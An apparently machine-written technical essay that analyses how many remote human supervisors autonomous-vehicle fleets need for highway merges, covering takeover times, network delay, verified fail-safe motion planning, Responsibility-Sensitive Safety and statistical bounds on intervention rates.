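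On average, cooperation added little beyond connecting the cars in any of the three counties. In Los Angeles at a 75% share, the average number of busy supervisors fell from 24.2 with unconnected cars to 13.0 with connected ones and 12.0 with cooperative ones. In Orange County it fell from 21.5 to 12.4 to 10.8. In San Bernardino it fell from 17.0 to 7.5, then rose slightly to 7.7.

This follows from how the simulated cars cooperate. Highway AVs that share their paths already trigger few calls, and when they change lanes to cooperate, they don't hold back the human drivers behind them, who cause most of the remaining calls. The theory in the earlier paper predicted a much larger benefit from cooperation because it assumed that each cooperative car blocks the lane.

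Some of the differences in peaks may also be due to chance. At a 50% share in San Bernardino, connected and cooperative cars both need 7.3 supervisors on average, and the gap between peaks of 27 and 33 comes only from the worst moment of each simulated day.

Cooperation also slows traffic a little. The average speed of all vehicles drops by less than 0.5% in Los Angeles and Orange counties, but in San Bernardino it drops by 0.4%, 1.6% and 3.1% as the AV share rises. The largest drop adds about half a minute to a 15-mile trip. Because San Bernardino also benefits least from cooperation, an operator there would do better to have its cars share their paths without changing lanes.

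### An average of 3.67 nines

Engineers often describe reliability by its number of nines, so that 99.93% has three and 99.9997% has five. Hickert and colleagues report that cooperative cars average 3.67 more nines than unconnected ones. Averaged over the three counties, the gain is one nine at a 25% AV share, four at 50% and six at 75%. An operator starting at a 25% share should therefore expect its unsupervised merges to become roughly ten times rarer, a much smaller improvement than the factor of several thousand implied by the overall average.

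These figures come from applying the loss formula to the hour with the most supervision tasks for each fleet. Both fleets are given the same number of supervisors, the peak for the cooperative fleet. In Los Angeles at a 75% share, the unconnected fleet therefore gets 38 supervisors, although its own peak was 67. The comparison is a fair measure of how much the cars' behaviour helps a fixed number of supervisors, but nobody would choose that number for an unconnected fleet.

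The day's average loads show why the gain is so large. With 38 supervisors, a load of 24.2 leaves about one call in 440 unsupervised, while a load of 12.0 leaves one in 830 million. Halving the load of an already adequate team makes it almost impossible for everyone to be busy at once, provided that calls are independent. Connected cars that don't cooperate have a load of 13.0, which leaves one call in 110 million unsupervised. So most of the six nines gained come from sharing paths, and less than one comes from changing lanes.

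Anyone who repeats this calculation has to remember that the service rate Hickert and colleagues print is really a mean task time. For an hour with $q$ tasks that take $b$ seconds of supervision in total, the correct offered load is

$$a = \frac{q}{3600}\times\frac{b}{q} = \frac{b}{3600},$$

which is simply the average number of supervisors busy during the hour. For 3,600 tasks of 6 seconds each, the load is 6, but the formula as printed gives 1/6.

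The mistake seems to be only in the text. At a 75% share, the correct loads, averaged over the day, give a gain of about six nines in each county, in line with the published result. The uninverted formula would give ten or more nines.

### Sharing supervisors between counties

The three counties border one another, so one team could plausibly serve all of them. Hickert and colleagues compare a shared team with three separate ones for cooperative cars at a 25% share. They find that the shared team needs fewer people and that the difference grows as the required reliability rises.

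The loss formula gives a rough estimate of the saving. The average loads in this scenario are 7.0 in Los Angeles, 5.8 in Orange County and 4.9 in San Bernardino, for a total of 17.7.

| Reliability | Three separate teams | One shared team | Supervisors saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37 | 27 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 46 | 32 | 14 |
| 99.9999% | 63 | 41 | 22 |

The busiest hour would need larger teams than these. The case for sharing teams across the counties would be stronger if their rush hours came at different times, and weaker if a regional storm hit all three at once.

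### A peak is not a limit

On the simulated day in Los Angeles at a 50% share, the smallest team that would have covered every triggered merge of unconnected cars had 48 members. This number is exact for that simulated day but only an estimate for other days.

If 2 August is statistically like 1 August, the two days are equally likely to have the higher peak. An operator who hires exactly enough people for the first day therefore has a nearly even chance of falling short on the second (slightly less than even, because the peaks could be equal). After n such days, the chance that the next day's peak exceeds all the earlier ones is at most 1/(n + 1), so an operator would need to staff for the highest peak of 19 days to bring that chance down to 5%. This reasoning requires no traffic model, but it assumes that the days are alike, and a holiday weekend or a wet Friday differs from an ordinary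 Wednesday in August.

Demand was also very uneven within the day, with a peak of 48 busy supervisors, about three times the average of 16.2. If calls came independently at a constant rate all day, the chance of finding 48 supervisors busy at a given moment would be less than one in a billion. The calls therefore came in busy periods or bunches, which the daily average doesn't show. The team's chart for a 25% share shows an afternoon spike in Los Angeles, which they cite as an example of how unpredictable demand can be.

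The reliability calculation partly addresses the problem, because it uses the busiest hour of the simulated day and allows for random variation in when calls arrive. Its result is an upper bound only if no hour on any other day has a higher load, and the study gives no evidence for that.

The simulation itself also introduces chance. Ramirez Sanchez, Raghavan and Wu (2023), in *Data-Driven Traffic Reconstruction and Kernel Methods for Identifying Stop-and-Go Congestion*, used a similar reconstruction to find stop-and-go waves in Los Angeles County. They warn that a single reconstruction could inflate or erase certain behaviours, so they reconstructed the same 15 minutes 100 times, varying departure times, speeds and driving styles, and calculated how often a wave appeared at each place. *Improving Crash Frequency Prediction from Simulated Traffic Conflicts* (2026), a smaller study of individual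 intersections in Leeds, also uses five simulations of each intersection to reduce random variation.

Hickert and colleagues give one peak for each scenario, with no range. Reconstructing 1 August a hundred times would show how much of the difference between, say, 36 and 41 supervisors is noise. To see what happens on a busier day, the team would have to load sensor counts from other dates.

### Comparison with real traffic

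The reconstruction is designed to match the number of cars passing each sensor, but the trigger depends on the distances between cars. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues point out that the sensors are thousands of feet apart, whereas the trigger's range is about 170 metres up the highway for a car at 30 metres per second. That car travels 900 metres in the 30 seconds covered by one count. In the earlier example of five cars on a ring, the probability of a conflict ranged from 0.17 to 0.5 depending on their spacing, although a sensor would have counted five cars in every case. In the simulation, the driver model determines that spacing.

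Hickert and colleagues did not check their simulated conflicts against recorded merges. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues had called more quantitative validation of the reconstruction a key goal for later work, and proposed comparing it with recorded vehicle paths or camera footage. The 2024 study replaced the driver values used in the original reconstruction, so validating the original would not automatically validate the newer version.

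Liang (2025), in *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators*, independently tested the simulator by converting scenes recorded by Waymo's cars into SUMO and comparing the simulated motion with what the road users actually did. SUMO scored 0.653 on a combined measure of realism that covers speed, interactions between vehicles and staying on the road. Simulators that learn from data can be more realistic over 8 seconds, but over 60 seconds their errors build up and cars drift off the road or collide, while SUMO stays stable. This stability supports using SUMO to simulate a whole day, but the test doesn't establish that SUMO gets the gaps at highway merges right.

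Better data for such a test now exist. *The Calibration Illusion in Traffic Microsimulation* (2026) proposes a benchmark for highway simulations that uses 40 hours of detailed vehicle paths from a four-mile stretch of interstate as ground truth. Researchers could apply the trigger to those recorded paths, then to a simulation given only the sensor counts for the same road and hours. If the simulation produced far fewer conflicts than the recording, every figure in the supervisor table except the whole-trip and every-merge baselines would probably be too low.

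## Whether a human can take over in time

The loss formula counts a merge as covered once a free supervisor receives it. The supervisor still has to notice the alert, work out from video what is happening around an unfamiliar car, take the controls and change the car's motion before it reaches the merge point. Hickert and colleagues assume low-latency connections, and their 2024 follow-up leaves the human factors to later research.

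In *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025), experts describe remote driving as a similar series of steps in which the operator waits, receives a notification, assesses the situation and then sends driving commands. In their description of remote assistance, the operator takes over once the car has reached a safe state, but a car merging at 45 miles per hour has no safe state in which to wait.

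### What the takeover studies timed

Hickert and colleagues support the follow-up's 5-second horizon with a meta-analysis of 129 studies, in which more than 80% of 520 mean takeover times were under 5 seconds. They also cite the robotaxi company Cruise, whose remote staff answered 98% of assistance sessions within three seconds.

The Cruise figure covers only the first step, answering the session. The person who answers may not yet have understood the scene or started to steer. In the other 2% of sessions, more than half of a 5-second horizon had passed before anyone answered.

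*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is a meta-analysis that measures take-over time from the takeover request or critical event until the driver first brakes, steers or presses a button. The drivers were already sitting in the vehicle, which was almost always a simulator. In their slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020), Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn that individual times could have been much longer than the mean times, and that the analysis covers how quickly drivers took over but not how well.

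A more recent review, *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), reports mean takeover times from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds across studies, with an average of 2.72 seconds. The slowest means are weak evidence of how quickly people can take over in an emergency. Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment with a mean of 19.8 seconds, but its drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. People take over faster when the situation is urgent, as it is in a merge. Many of the drivers in these studies were also busy with a phone or another task, which slows people down, whereas a supervisor is paid to wait for the alert.

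We can roughly estimate how many people take much longer than the mean to take over. Where a study gave only a median, Zhang and colleagues estimated the mean by multiplying the median by 1.123, a ratio they took from 14 studies that reported both. If individual times follow a lognormal distribution, as is often assumed for reaction times, the ratio of mean to median is $e^{\sigma^2/2}$, so the spread $\sigma$ is about 0.48. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, about 7% of people would then take longer than 5 seconds and 0.7% longer than 8. This is only an illustration, but it shows that the mean can be well within the time available even when far more than one takeover in a million is late.

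### Touching the brake is not stopping the car

The studies measure takeover time up to the driver's first action, when the car is still moving at nearly full speed. With the same 5-second horizon and 1.5 m/s² acceleration cap as before, a merging car travelling at 20 metres per second comes within reach of the merge point when it is 118.75 metres away. If the supervisor finds no gap and has to stop the car on the ramp, hard braking at 6 m/s² takes 33 metres. The car covers the other 85 metres in 4.3 seconds, so the supervisor has to start braking within that time. Gentler braking at 3 m/s² has to start within 2.6 seconds, which is less than the average takeover time.

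With an 8-second horizon, the supervisor is called when the car is 208 metres away, and the deadline for hard braking becomes 8.7 seconds. The table applies the lognormal example to both deadlines. The last column adds an assumed 1.5 seconds to every takeover for radio delay and for understanding a scene on a screen.

| Horizon | Deadline for hard braking | Late, at in-car speed | Late, 1.5 seconds slower |
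|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 4.3 seconds | 12% | 39% |
| 8 seconds | 8.7 seconds | 0.4% | 1.2% |

A 5-second horizon is too short for a worrying share of the merges that go wrong, which are the ones the supervisor is there to handle. Many merges, though, need only a small change of speed, which leaves more time to take over than a full stop does.

### Driving from a desk

A remote supervisor cannot feel the car's motion or hear the sounds a driver in the car would hear, and must work with a delay, according to earlier research reviewed in *Introducing ROADS*. The paper also describes a project in which 15 people monitored ten automated trucks and dealt with five events, handling two of them with a steering wheel and pedals. The participants complained that they lacked the information to control the vehicle consciously, and they wanted a 360-degree view around it.

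Transmission delay counts twice, because the supervisor sees an old picture and the command then takes time to reach the car. Aurora (2026) and six other companies answered questions about their remote staff in letters to US Senator Edward Markey, and some gave figures for delay. Waymo reported a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A round trip therefore takes about 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, during which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels about 6 or 10 metres. A guarantee must also cover the half of transmissions that are slower than the median.

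Sending a more detailed picture can take much longer. In laboratory tests of 5G connections, *FleetAgent* reports delays of 800 to 1,000 milliseconds for about 25 megabytes of raw images on a public network, and 430 to 460 milliseconds on a private one. Compact messages that list lanes, nearby vehicles and the car's plan took 80 to 200 milliseconds on the public network. A diagram drawn from those messages would show a supervisor only what the car's own software had detected, and the supervisor is there because that software isn't fully trusted.

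*FleetAgent* also produces a written summary of the scene, meant to help an operator who has just switched vehicles. Generating it takes 4.4 seconds on average, which is longer than the braking deadline on a 5-second horizon. The summary could help a supervisor only if the system started writing it before the call.

In the road-works experiment in *Introducing ROADS*, each of the 23 participants handled 30 requests from simulated cars travelling at about 120 km/h, with one to four requests active at the same time. They guided the cars by using a mouse to draw a path, place points along one, or choose from paths the system offered. Performance got worse when they handled several requests at once, and pilot tests had shown that handling four was very demanding. Participants resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the path themselves.

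These conditions were much easier than those of a merge. The participants had 120 seconds to resolve all the requests, the simulation had no communication delay, and the cars still controlled their own speed and avoided collisions. Each car started with 200 metres of path already planned, enough for 6 seconds at its initial speed. If the participant took too long after that, a traffic jam formed in the car's lane.

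*Introducing ROADS* cites a much stronger objection from Cummings and others, who argue that requiring a remote operator to take over at high speed within seconds would be unsafe. They expect safe takeovers only when the vehicle is moving at less than 10 miles per hour or has already pulled over. Tesla similarly caps remote driving at 10 miles per hour, and writes in its letter that staff can take control only at 2 miles per hour or less. Waymo writes that it avoids remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to delay than giving advice. The merging analysis needs a human to take control at highway speed, which none of the seven companies describes.

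### Waiting and switching

A large reserve of staff means long waits between calls, and people who wait for hours may react badly when a call comes. Hickert and colleagues see the reserve as an advantage because a team that rarely works at capacity has an easier job. In the simulated Los Angeles scenario with cooperative cars and a 50% AV share, however, there are 36 supervisors, an average of 11.3 are busy, and tasks take about 6 seconds. Each supervisor would get a new car every 19 seconds, or almost 190 unfamiliar scenes an hour averaged over the whole day, so waiting would not be the main problem. At a tenth of that demand, calls would still come about every three minutes.

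Zhang and colleagues found that drivers who had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment were faster the next time, so frequent calls to take over have some benefit. But another review, *Simulating automated vehicle take-overs*, concludes that fatigue significantly affects how well people drive after taking control. A supervisor near the end of a shift might therefore brake promptly but still choose the wrong gap. Takeover times measured in short sessions with rested drivers would not reveal this problem.

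### When more supervisors stop helping

A call goes uncovered if every supervisor is busy, or if one is free but takes effective control too late. Let $q$ be the share of answered calls in which the human is too late. The uncovered share is then

$$U = P_k + (1-P_k)\,q.$$

This formula doesn't require lateness and staffing to be independent, because $q$ counts only the calls that someone answers. But $q$ can change with conditions, such as when a network slowdown during a storm makes every supervisor late at once.

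If $P_k$ is one in a million and $q$ is 2%, the uncovered share is 2.0001%. An unlimited team would still leave 2% uncovered. The next table uses the earlier example of 1,200 calls an hour and an offered load of 10.

| Supervisors | No late takeovers | 0.1% late | 2% late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0.71% | 0.81% | 2.7% |
| 21 | 0.089% | 0.19% | 2.1% |
| 24 | 0.0073% | 0.11% | 2.0% |
| 29 | 0.00005% | 0.10% | 2.0% |

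With 29 supervisors, a call comes in while everyone is busy once every 68 days. But if 2% of takeovers are late, 24 calls go uncovered every hour. The eight people who raise staffing reliability from 99.9% to 99.9999% therefore make almost no difference to the number of uncovered calls, and an operator would do better to spend their wages on making takeovers faster.

A late takeover, like an unanswered request, does not always cause a crash. It could occasionally be worse than no takeover, if the human brakes just as the software has committed to a gap. Either way, a claim that humans supervise 99.9999% of triggered merges requires the failure rate $q$ to be below one in a million. An experiment of ordinary size cannot show that. Even if all 690 requests in *Introducing ROADS* had succeeded and were independent, they would show with 95% confidence only that the failure rate was below 0.43%.

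### Ways to gain time

As Hickert and colleagues argue, the supervisor gains some time because vehicles rarely use their maximum acceleration. If the merging car accelerated at 1.5 m/s² until the human braked, the deadline for hard braking would be 3.1 seconds instead of the 4.3 calculated for a steady speed. But even 4.3 seconds is less than the nominal 5. The argument works better on slow ramps, where a car travelling at a steady 10 m/s has a deadline of 6 seconds.

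Lengthening the horizon to 8 seconds helps much more. Zhang and colleagues summarise two earlier reviews. According to one, less than 7 seconds of warning is insufficient for a fully distracted driver, and according to the other, 10 seconds is adequate. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) cites evidence that each extra second of warning adds 0.2 to 0.3 seconds to the takeover. At that rate, three more seconds of warning still leave a net gain of at least 2.1 seconds. Drivers probably choose some of the slower response.

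A longer horizon requires a larger team. If the conflict probability rises in proportion to each highway car's reach, from 0.40 to 0.68, the offered load goes from 10 to 17, and 99.9% reliability takes 31 supervisors instead of 21. In the lognormal example at in-car speed, uncovered calls fall from about 140 an hour to about 9, even though the total number of calls is much higher. The ten extra supervisors are well worth hiring if they make the longer horizon possible, but they would be nearly useless if the horizon stayed short.

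An operator could also warn supervisors before the car reaches the ramp, since the car knows its route. Suppose a supervisor starts watching every merging car 6 seconds before it comes within reach and, if no conflict arises, leaves once the car has merged. The 1,200 merges with a conflict then take 36 seconds each, and the other 1,800 take about 12. The load is 18, and 99.9% reliability takes 32 supervisors, about as many as for the 8-second horizon. But the supervisor now has 10.3 seconds to start braking hard and has already seen the ramp. Early warning therefore looks like the better use of the extra staff, provided that supervisors stay attentive to cars that usually don't need them.

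Neither a longer horizon nor an early warning helps if the connection fails during the merge. If it fails in one merge out of 1,000, $q$ is at least 0.1% however quickly the supervisors react, unless the car can reach safety without them.

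## Cars that keep a verified safe stop in place of a human

A car that can always reach safety by itself doesn't depend on a supervisor's reaction time or on a radio link. Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich has developed software that lets a car carry out a manoeuvre only if it has already found a fallback, such as braking to a stop in a safe place, and verified that the fallback avoids a collision under any lawful motion of the surrounding traffic. Althoff and Dolan (2014), in *Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, tested an early form of this check on an automated car at Carnegie Mellon University.

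### The verification loop

In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff place the check between the software that plans the car's path and the controller that steers and brakes. The check runs on every new plan, so the planner can be an uncertified neural network.

The loop starts by predicting every position each nearby road user could occupy over the next few seconds. This is a two-dimensional version of the reachable distance in the merging trigger. After 3 seconds, a car that can accelerate at up to 8 m/s² in any direction could be anywhere within 36 metres of where it would have been had it kept the same speed and direction.

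Sets that large soon cover the whole road, so the software shrinks them using traffic rules. In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) assume that drivers stay below 120% of the speed limit, don't reverse, keep out of oncoming lanes, give way where they must, and leave a safe distance when they merge in front of the automated car. Each rule gives a set that contains all lawful motion, so the overlap of these sets contains it too. Leaving out a rule only makes the prediction more cautious. The software also adds imaginary vehicles and pedestrians at the edges of the sensors' view, in case real ones are hidden there.

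Next, the software looks for a fallback that avoids all these sets. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, let the car follow its intended path up to the last moment at which they can still guarantee an escape, and start the fallback there. The fallback may brake or swerve into the next lane. It has to end in an "invariably safe" state, meaning one from which the car can avoid collisions indefinitely. A standstill in a suitable place qualifies, and so does driving far enough behind the vehicle ahead. That distance is

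$$\Delta = \frac{v^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f} + v\delta,$$

where $v$ and $b$ are the car's speed and braking rate, $v_f$ and $b_f$ are those of the vehicle ahead, and $\delta$ is the car's reaction time. (This form applies when the vehicle ahead can brake at least as hard.) If both travel at 30 metres per second, the car brakes at 4 m/s² after 0.3 seconds, and the vehicle ahead can brake at 8 m/s², the distance is 65 metres.

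If the software finds such a fallback, the car follows the new plan. If not, it continues with the last verified plan, including its fallback. Pek and colleagues store this plan in a separate memory so that the car can still execute it if the main computer fails.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) points out that gentler braking is more comfortable but takes longer, so the software must predict further ahead, the predicted sets grow, and more plans fail. As a compromise, the paper uses braking at 4 m/s², which stops a car from 20 m/s in 5 seconds, compared with 10 seconds at 2 m/s².

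### Why safety carries over

The safety argument is a proof by induction. The car starts at a standstill and stays there if the software can't verify a first plan. The inductive step assumes that the car is following a verified plan at some later step. If the next plan passes verification, the car has a new fallback; otherwise it keeps the old one. That fallback remains valid because the software checked it against everything that other road users could lawfully do, including whatever they have just done.

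*Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026) uses the same argument for planning around hidden traffic. Its two stated assumptions are that the car starts in a safe state with a safe plan and that the predicted sets are exact or too large. If a set is too small, perhaps because a sensor missed a motorcycle, the argument fails at that step.

Emergency braking alone doesn't guarantee a safe stop. In *AutoAgent0* (2026), a car that finds no acceptable plan brakes conservatively, but nobody has verified in advance that this braking is safe. It may end in a collision even when it is the best option available.

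### A highway merge

On a ramp, the car can wait anywhere before the merge point. At 20 metres per second, with a 0.3-second reaction time and braking at 4 m/s², it needs 56 metres to stop. Until it is 56 metres from the merge point, its fallback is to brake on the ramp, regardless of highway traffic. After that, it can't stop in time and needs a verified fallback on the highway.

That fallback can be something other than a stop. *SanDRA* (2025), which applies this kind of verification to driving decisions made by a language model, verifies that the car can follow the vehicle ahead at a safe distance. Another option is a shoulder beyond the merge point, and in a highway example from Pek and colleagues, the car's fallback is to swerve onto one.

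The traffic approaching from behind is harder to satisfy. In *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2024), a car that has to yield may enter only if the approaching vehicle could hold its speed until the merging car is clear and then still brake to a stop. The approaching vehicle must therefore be at least

$$D = v_h t + B(v_h)$$

from the merge point, where $v_h$ is its speed, $t$ is the time the merging car needs to get clear, and $B(v_h)$ is the approaching vehicle's stopping distance. Suppose the merging car is clear once it is 30 metres past the merge point. From its last stopping point, it has 86 metres to cover, which takes 4.3 seconds at 20 metres per second. A highway car travelling at 30 metres per second and braking at 6 m/s² must then be at least 204 metres away.

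If the merging car has stopped 10 metres before the merge point, it needs 7.3 seconds to get clear while accelerating at 1.5 m/s², and the required distance grows to 294 metres, or 9.8 seconds of clear road. If 600 highway cars an hour arrive at random, the average wait for such a gap is 15 seconds. The wait rises to 66 seconds at 1,200 cars an hour and to more than 4 minutes at 1,800. The gaps would have to be even longer if the prediction included highway drivers speeding up. The car stays safe throughout, but with 1,200 highway cars an hour and 1,000 vehicles an hour on the ramp, about 18 vehicles would queue behind it during an average wait.

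### When another driver breaks the rules

The merging trigger assumes only limits on acceleration, whereas this method also assumes that drivers obey traffic rules. When a driver breaks a rule, Koschi and Althoff's software stops applying that rule to the driver, or raises the assumed limit to the measured value plus a margin. For instance, if a highway driver is going at 140% of the speed limit, the software predicts speeds up to 150% of the limit.

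Before the point of no return, the larger set makes the merge plan fail, and the car brakes on the ramp. After that point, the car may have no verified way out. If a driver behind speeds up and refuses to brake, the merging car can try to accelerate or swerve, but the proof no longer covers it. Pek and Althoff emphasise that one could then prove the other driver broke the law, which helps to assign blame but doesn't protect the passengers.

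Koschi and Althoff counted how often they had to relax their assumptions during test drives around Munich. For motor vehicles, the software raised the speeding limit in 0.21% of cases, raised the acceleration limit in 0.03%, and relaxed the lane and road rules in 2.27%. For pedestrians, it raised the speed limit of 2 metres per second in 5.83% of cases. Most of the violations came from measurement errors or gaps in the map rather than bad driving. Whatever the cause, an assumption that fails in 0.21% of cases, or about one in 480, can't by itself support a claim of one failure in a million.

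### How often the car needed its fallback

Pek and Althoff ran 127 experiments with a BMW 7-series, and the car remained safe in all of them. In some, a deliberately bad planner chose random speeds and made the car weave from side to side. In one of these, the car accelerated towards a foam dummy at about 10 metres per second, and the fallback stopped the car directly in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder. These tests show that a real car can follow the computed fallbacks, but the planned speeds went no higher than 15 metres per second, well below the speed of a normal highway merge.

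In a separate study, Pek and Althoff measured how often ordinary driving would require the fallback. In March 2019, a human drove a 17-kilometre route of urban and country roads four times in afternoon traffic. Pek and Althoff later ran the check on the recordings, treating the driver's inputs as the plan. They report results for the drive that would have required the fallback most often. In that drive, 101 of 6,157 checks (1.64%) found no new fallback, so the car would have had to use the previous one.

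| Reason for the failed check | Checks | Judged unsafe? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | yes |
| Pedestrian stepped into the road | 3 | yes |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the software | 33 | no |
| Solver failed to find an existing fallback | 14 | no |
| Vehicle drove off the map | 7 | no |

They call this an intervention rate, but it is the safety software that intervenes, not a human. The percentage counts checks, not separate events. The checks ran about four times a second, so the failures add up to roughly 25 seconds of the drive. The longest unnecessary fallback would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by about 30%. Since none would have lasted longer, the 54 unnecessary failures must have come in at least seven episodes, or about one every 2.5 kilometres.

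Pek and Althoff conclude that the method doesn't make driving overly conservative. That seems fair for following a lane, especially since a careful planner would keep its distance and better software would include the right-of-way rules. Without the failed checks from those two causes, the rate falls to about 0.7%. But the driver had the right of way on most of the route, and a merging car doesn't have it. Because the human kept driving after each failed check, the recordings also can't show how often an automated car would have stopped completely, or for how long.

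More recent work aims to make driving less cautious without giving up the proof. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses online learning to estimate the sets of states that other drivers can reach. It proves that, under its assumptions, if a feasible plan exists at one step, another will exist at the next. A set learned from past behaviour could be too small if a driver who has been predictable so far does something new.

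### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, proposed a simpler set of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance technology. Instead of searching for a new fallback at every step, RSS fixes safe distances in advance and requires the car to respond, usually by braking, when a distance becomes too short. For a car following another, the minimum distance is

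$$d_{min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+a\rho)^2}{2b_{min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{max}},$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, may accelerate at up to $a$ during its reaction time $\rho$, and then brakes at $b_{min}$ or harder. The front car, at speed $v_f$, brakes at no more than $b_{max}$.

The safe following distance depends heavily on the assumed braking rates. At 30 m/s, with a 1-second reaction time during which the rear car accelerates at 1.5 m/s², the distance is 99 metres if the rear car brakes at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². If both brake at 6 m/s², it is 38 metres. Other drivers are more likely to cut into the longer gap, but the shorter one is unsafe if the front car can brake harder than the rear car.

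Pek and Althoff object that RSS relies on other drivers following common-sense rules and lacks a formal specification. Their own method also relies on other drivers following rules, though they state their assumptions about the law explicitly and can adjust them for each driver. The objection about formal specification is weaker now that *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) has formalised RSS and used a theorem prover to show that it prevents collisions along the direction of travel. RSS still depends on how others drive, and *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes it as promising zero accidents if all cars follow the rules.

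According to *eRSS-RAMP* (2024), the original RSS paper says that highway merges need different distances and responses but doesn't specify them. *eRSS-RAMP* proposes its own definitions, with separate ones for cooperative and uncooperative drivers.

### Requests that can wait

With a verified fallback, no human has to react within seconds. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) sets out an order of responses for robots in general. The robot first tries a safe stop, then backs up to an earlier state where it had options, then searches again for a plan, and asks a human to take control only if these fail. Many stops need no human. For example, in a parking-lot test by Koschi and Althoff, a BMW stopped for a pedestrian and verified a new manoeuvre once the person had walked away.

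Requests from stopped cars can wait in a queue, so the team can be much smaller. In the earlier example of 1,200 calls an hour and 30-second tasks, urgent takeovers needed 21 supervisors for 99.9% reliability and 29 for 99.9999%. If the same calls came from stopped cars, 12 people could answer them after an average wait of about 7 seconds, and fewer than one car in 100 would wait longer than a minute. These waiting times come from the Erlang C formula, which assumes exponentially distributed task lengths and a team larger than the offered load, which is 10 here.

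Each car then stops for about 37 seconds on average, including the time spent on the task. With one request every 3 seconds, about 12 cars are stopped at any moment, and they can block traffic.

However, a human adviser often can't shorten the stop when a car is waiting to merge. With 1,200 highway cars an hour, about one in six cars waiting at the end of the ramp would still be there after two minutes. If each asked for help, the human could confirm that the road is busy but couldn't create a gap. Human advice is more useful when the software has made a mistake, such as predicting that an oncoming car will turn across the road when that car has to give way.

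None of these works proves a limit on the human intervention rate. Their theorems show that the car remains safe under the stated assumptions, however often it stops. A car that never verifies its first plan never leaves the kerb, yet it still satisfies the induction proof. *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* therefore requires developers to report how often a robot uses its fallbacks alongside its collision rate.

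If cars begin $f$ fallbacks an hour and a share $r$ of those fallbacks end in a stop that needs a human, they request human help $fr$ times an hour. To certify a limit on human work, an operator would need upper bounds on $f$, $r$ and the time each request takes. The Munich study gives a rough idea of $f$ on one 17-kilometre route but doesn't measure $r$.

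## Limits estimated from driving data

An operator can also use driving data to estimate upper bounds on how often cars stop and ask for help. It can either log miles and count interventions, or adjust the rule that makes a car ask for help until the car's errors and requests are both rare enough on a set of test cases.

### Counting interventions over logged miles

The earlier limit of 0.3% after 1,000 merges without an intervention comes from a simple formula, which works for miles too. Suppose a car needs a human with probability $p$ in any given mile, independently of every other mile. The probability of driving $n$ miles without an intervention is $(1-p)^n$, which is close to $e^{-pn}$ when $p$ is small. To get a 95% limit, the analyst finds the rate at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

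$$e^{-pn} = 0.05, \qquad p = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Any higher rate makes the clean record even less likely. After 100,000 miles without an intervention, the limit is therefore 3 per 100,000 miles.

If there were $k$ interventions, the analyst finds the expected number $m$ at which seeing $k$ or fewer would have a 5% chance. For rare, independent events, the count follows a Poisson distribution, so $m$ solves

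$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \frac{e^{-m}m^i}{i!} = 0.05.$$

For five interventions in 100,000 miles, $m$ is 10.5, so the data can't rule out a rate twice the observed one.

| Interventions in 100,000 miles | 95% upper limit | Limit divided by observed count |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | – |
| 1 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 10.5 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 29.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 118 | 1.2 |

The operator has to decide in advance how far to drive. An operator that restarts its count after every intervention will eventually see almost any car go 30,000 miles without one. If the true rate is one intervention per 8,000 miles, reaching such a stretch takes about 330,000 miles of driving on average, and the operator can then wrongly claim a rate below one per 10,000.

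Interventions with a common cause also invalidate the calculation. If a flooded street always produces five interventions, five interventions in the record are one event. The upper limit for one event is 4.7 per 100,000 miles, so the limit for interventions is five times that, or about 24, instead of 10.5.

### Why fatalities need so many more miles

The best-known use of the clean-record formula is in *Driving to Safety*, where Kalra and Paddock calculated how far autonomous cars would have to drive to show that they kill people no more often than human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in the United States. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to drive that far.

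That is the best case, because it assumes that nobody dies during the test. If the fleet's fatality rate were near the human one, the fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to estimate that rate to within 20%. This would take 400 years and cause about 96 deaths.

Interventions are much easier to bound because they are much more common. The table uses the same fleet and formula. The human rates are Kalra and Paddock's, and the intervention rate is only an illustration.

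| Event | Rate to rule out | Clean miles needed | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 per 100 million miles | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 per 100 million miles | 3.9 million | 65 days |
| Reported crash | 190 per 100 million miles | 1.6 million | 26 days |
| Human intervention | 1 per 10,000 miles | 30,000 | 12 hours |

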